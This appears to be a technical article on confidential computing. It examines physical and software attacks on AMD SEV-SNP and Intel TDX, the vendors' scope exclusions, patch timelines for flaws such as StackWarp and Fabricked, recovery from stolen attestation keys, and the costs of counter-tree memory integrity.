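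New firmware was enough in both cases, but it would not be enough for Battering RAM, which is also cheap and does similar harm. AMD's response therefore seems to depend on whether firmware can solve the problem, and the scope rule matters mostly when it can't.

### The dispute over what customers were promised

The vendors defend themselves by citing documents they published before the attacks. AMD stated in 2020 which attacks it did not aim to stop. Intel cites its 2021 paper on SGX for servers, which explained that the company had given up the integrity tree to protect far more memory. Customers who read those papers knew that the encryption would not withstand tampering with the memory bus.

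De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing should protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the server. A year earlier, the Battering RAM team had also named cloud employees as likely attackers. The team predicted that a more advanced board would work on DDR5 because the underlying weakness remained, and DDRop confirmed the prediction.

Intel's own wording partly supports the researchers. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) defines TDX as protecting confidential VMs from "the hypervisor, host OS, and cloud administrator". This is accurate for an administrator who attacks through software, but the definition omits that an administrator who physically attaches an interposer to the server is out of scope. Journalists have repeated the broader claim. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* describes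 these technologies as designed to protect data even from malicious insiders, a few paragraphs before reporting that Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks. An Ars Technica article that Georgia Tech quotes on its website attributes "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" to companies large and small that use TEEs.

The written exclusions mean that the chips did not break their specifications, but they don't help a customer who chose a confidential VM because they distrusted the provider. The provider can open the server at any time, so that customer still has to rely on its good conduct. The exclusions matter much less to a customer worried about outside intruders or about administrators who never enter the building.

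### What operators say about physical access

Intel tells customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. It says owners can show which platforms they control by identifying their platform certificates. This puts the burden on operators, whose public answers are mostly general. Google points to the security of its data centers, Apple to its public hardware record and Flashbots to its list of approved clouds.

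Neither these measures nor systems such as Proof of Cloud give customers evidence that nobody has opened a particular server. Such evidence would require regular inspections by someone the provider doesn't control, with results that customers can link to individual machines.

### Software attacks: from report to patch

AMD accepts that SEV-SNP should withstand a hostile hypervisor and a hostile BIOS. For most attacks of this kind, it has released fixes, so the question is how long they take. StackWarp on the fourth-generation Genoa servers shows how many steps there are:

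| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Researchers report the flaw to AMD |
| July 14, 2025 | AMD releases corrected microcode |
| December 15, 2025 | AMD gives server makers platform firmware with the fix |
| January 15, 2026 | AMD and the researchers make the flaw public |
| February 27, 2026 | AMD publishes the version numbers that customers can check in an attestation report |

AMD delivered the fix for StackWarp (CVE-2025-29943) in platform firmware, the package from which a server maker builds its BIOS. AMD dates the fix to June 30, 2025 for Turin and September 4 for Milan. Fixes for the embedded versions of the chips took longer. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that some of their platform firmware would arrive in April, though AMD's revised bulletin gives February 2.

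Operators can sometimes patch a server without waiting for a new BIOS. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes two kinds of update. A cold update rewrites the BIOS image and takes effect when the server restarts. A hot update loads new SEV firmware or microcode into a running server. For StackWarp, AMD lists microcode and platform firmware as alternatives, so a cloud company with Genoa servers could have protected its guests five months before the December package by loading the microcode.

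The ETH Zurich team reported Fabricked in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD delivered platform firmware for Turin on November 26, for Milan on December 2 and for Genoa on December 15. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on April 14 under the number CVE-2025-54510, lists no separate microcode or SEV firmware, so every operator needed a new BIOS from its server maker.

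In its bulletin on Fabricked, AMD mentions only some Zen 5 products when describing the flaw, but also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4. AMD scored the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers had used the attack to decrypt guests' memory.

A customer can check for the Fabricked fix in the SEV-SNP firmware part of the TCB version. The minimum is hexadecimal 1D on Milan, 1C on Genoa and 5 on Turin. AMD published these numbers more than four months after the first firmware with the fix. During that time, a customer with an older minimum had no public reason to raise it and would have accepted a server without the fix.

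RMPocalypse, an attack by Schlüter and Shinde, is tracked as CVE-2025-0033 and has a severity score of 6.0. AMD reproduced the attack and classed it as a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. AMD had released fixes by the time it published its bulletin on October 13, 2025, as The Hacker News (2025) also reported.

AMD's release dates are a poor guide to when a given server became safe. After AMD delivers platform firmware, each server maker has to build and test a BIOS for each of its motherboards. MiTAC Computing, for example, lists the affected platforms and fixed BIOS versions for each AMD bulletin on its security page. The cloud company then has to install the BIOS and restart the server, which means moving or interrupting the guests on it. AMD and the server makers cannot tell a customer when this has happened. The customer can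 confirm it only from the attestation report, and only if the fix changes something in the report.

AMD's SEV firmware fix for Mior and microcode fix for Skyfall both date from August 12, 2026. The researchers published both attacks in the second week of November. The Hacker News reported at the time that AMD planned to give server makers platform firmware for Skyfall that month and for Mior in December, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. The website for *Mior* already links to the attack's source code. Operators who had not loaded the August updates separately were therefore exposed to a published attack while they waited for a BIOS update.

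### BadFuse and the known side channels

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy, which lets an attacker run code on a Milan chip's secure processor, to AMD on January 6, 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until February 24 and later until May 12, because it also affected a line of workstation processors. On April 8 they reported BadFuse, which uses that access to extract the chip's root secret. Three weeks later AMD replied that an internal expert did not believe "any action is necessary". AMD reasoned that an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

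The dependency doesn't protect anyone who accepts attestation reports from Milan chips, because an attacker who owns one can always reinstall the flawed firmware.

To counter MilanLaunchy, AMD advises securing the flash chip that holds the firmware and, if necessary, rewriting it with an official image. This helps a buyer who fears that somebody tampered with a server before delivery, but it doesn't stop owners from attacking their own chips. A customer can avoid that risk only by refusing reports from Milan processors or accepting them only from chips whose owner they trust.

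AMD also declines to treat most side channels as new vulnerabilities, even when a hypervisor can exploit them through software alone. It used nearly the same words for SNPeek in February 2026 and for TDXRay, calling the techniques already known, documented and out of scope. It took a similar position in May in its *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026). Those features let a host divide its cache and memory bandwidth among guests and measure how much each one uses, and the measurements can reveal what a guest is doing.

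PowerHooK makes the processor run parts of a guest's code repeatedly and discard the results while the hypervisor reads the chip's power consumption. The repetition makes a faint signal readable, and the researchers recovered parts of an encryption key. AMD (2026) considers the attack another way to exploit known vulnerabilities, but also points to a setting that hides the power readings from the hypervisor.

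In each case AMD leaves the remaining mitigation to developers of guest software and recommends constant-time code. For PowerHooK it also recommends algorithms that resist power analysis. Developers of cryptographic libraries can reasonably follow this advice, and many already do, but it is much harder to apply to other software that handles private data. TDXRay, for example, recovered prompts from a tokenizer, whose developers had no reason to treat it as cryptographic code.

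Intel took a different view of one technique in TDXdown because TDX has a countermeasure against single-stepping. In *TDXDown* (2024), Intel accepts that slowing the core defeats the purpose of that countermeasure, but still describes the result as making existing vulnerabilities in the guest's cryptographic software easier to exploit.

### Recovering from a stolen key

A fix can stop attackers from stealing more keys, but any key they already have still works until customers reject it. Chip makers can get customers to reject stolen keys in two ways.

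The first response is to raise the TCB version. Suppose 10,000 processors run version 4 of the firmware, and an attacker has used a flaw in it to copy one processor's signing key. The chip maker releases version 5, which fixes the flaw and gives each updated processor a new key. Once customers require version 5, they reject all version 4 keys, including the stolen one, so nobody has to find out which processor it came from. But operators have to update all 10,000 processors, because customers will reject any still on version 4.

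This recovery works only if the update closes the route by which the key leaked. No update stops an interposer from recording the memory bus, so an attacker using TEE.fail could update the tapped server and extract its version 5 key as well. Recovery also fails against BadFuse, because the root secret yields the keys for all later versions.

The second way is to revoke one processor. The chip maker adds that processor's certificate to a list of certificates that customers should reject. This leaves the other 9,999 unaffected, but the chip maker has to know which certificate to add.

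Any forged quote identifies the stolen key, because it has to include the matching certificate. The TEE.fail researchers announced their forgery, but one that nobody announces is hard to recognise. A careless thief might sign a quote with impossible contents, or the processor's owner might notice a quote that its machine never produced. A careful thief who copies the expected measurement and uses the key only a few times leaves neither clue.

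If the chip maker knows that one of the 10,000 keys has leaked but not which one, it must revoke them all to be sure of revoking the stolen key. That would cut off every honest operator, and an attacker with an interposer could then repeat the attack on a replacement processor. A list of approved machines avoids much of this problem because it excludes most stolen keys even if nobody has discovered the theft.

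### A tree of counters

The lasting remedy for memory replay is for the processor to check that each piece of data is the latest version. The original SGX did this with a tree of counters, and the same method would work for confidential VMs if the hardware could handle the overhead.

Every 64-byte line of memory gets a counter that goes up by one each time the processor writes the line. The processor includes the counter when it computes the line's authentication code. Suppose a line's counter is 6 and the processor writes new data, raising the counter to 7. If a DDRop board drops that write, the old data stays in memory with a code computed from 6. On the next read, the processor checks the code against 7, finds a mismatch and stops.

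An attacker could also restore the old counter, so the counters need protection too. Eight of them fit in one 64-byte node, together with the node's authentication code. Each node has its own counter in a node one level up, which also holds eight, and so on until a single node remains. The processor keeps that node's counter on the chip. To pass off old data as current, the attacker would have to replace every node on the path to the top and also change the on-chip counter, which they can't reach.

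Each level has an eighth as many nodes as the one below. For M bytes of memory, the number of levels is log₈(M / 64), rounded up, and the counters take up

M × (1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + …) = M / 7

A memory of 128 MiB has 2²¹ lines, and dividing by eight seven times leaves one node. A server with 1 TiB has 2³⁴ lines and needs twelve levels:

| | 128 MiB | 1 TiB |
|---|---|---|
| Levels in the tree | 7 | 12 |
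| Memory used by counters | 18 MiB | 146 GiB |
| Levels still in memory if 5 MiB of counters fit on the chip | 1 | 5 |

The last row gives a rough idea of the effect on speed. The upper levels are small enough for the processor to keep on the chip and use without further checks. A read then needs at most one extra trip to fetch a counter on the smaller memory, but up to five on the larger one, and each trip competes with the guests' own traffic. Real processors would keep recently used nodes, so a program that works through its memory in order would slow down less than one that jumps around. The authentication codes for the data itself, at 8 bytes per line, take up another eighth of memory, which brings the total close to the 25% that the original SGX needed.

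Intel's cryptographic integrity mode stores each memory line's authentication code in the spare error-correction bits. Intel says this uses no extra memory or bandwidth, but it leaves less room for correcting errors, which makes the memory somewhat less reliable. Adding counters to this mode would bring back most of the overhead of an integrity tree.

If the processor also mixed the counters into the encryption, as the original SGX did, the dictionaries used in WireTap and TEE.fail would be useless. But a counter tree would not have stopped RMPocalypse or StackWarp. In RMPocalypse, the false entry reaches memory as an ordinary write from one of the processor's own cores, so its counter would be correct. The error in StackWarp occurs inside the core, before anything reaches memory.
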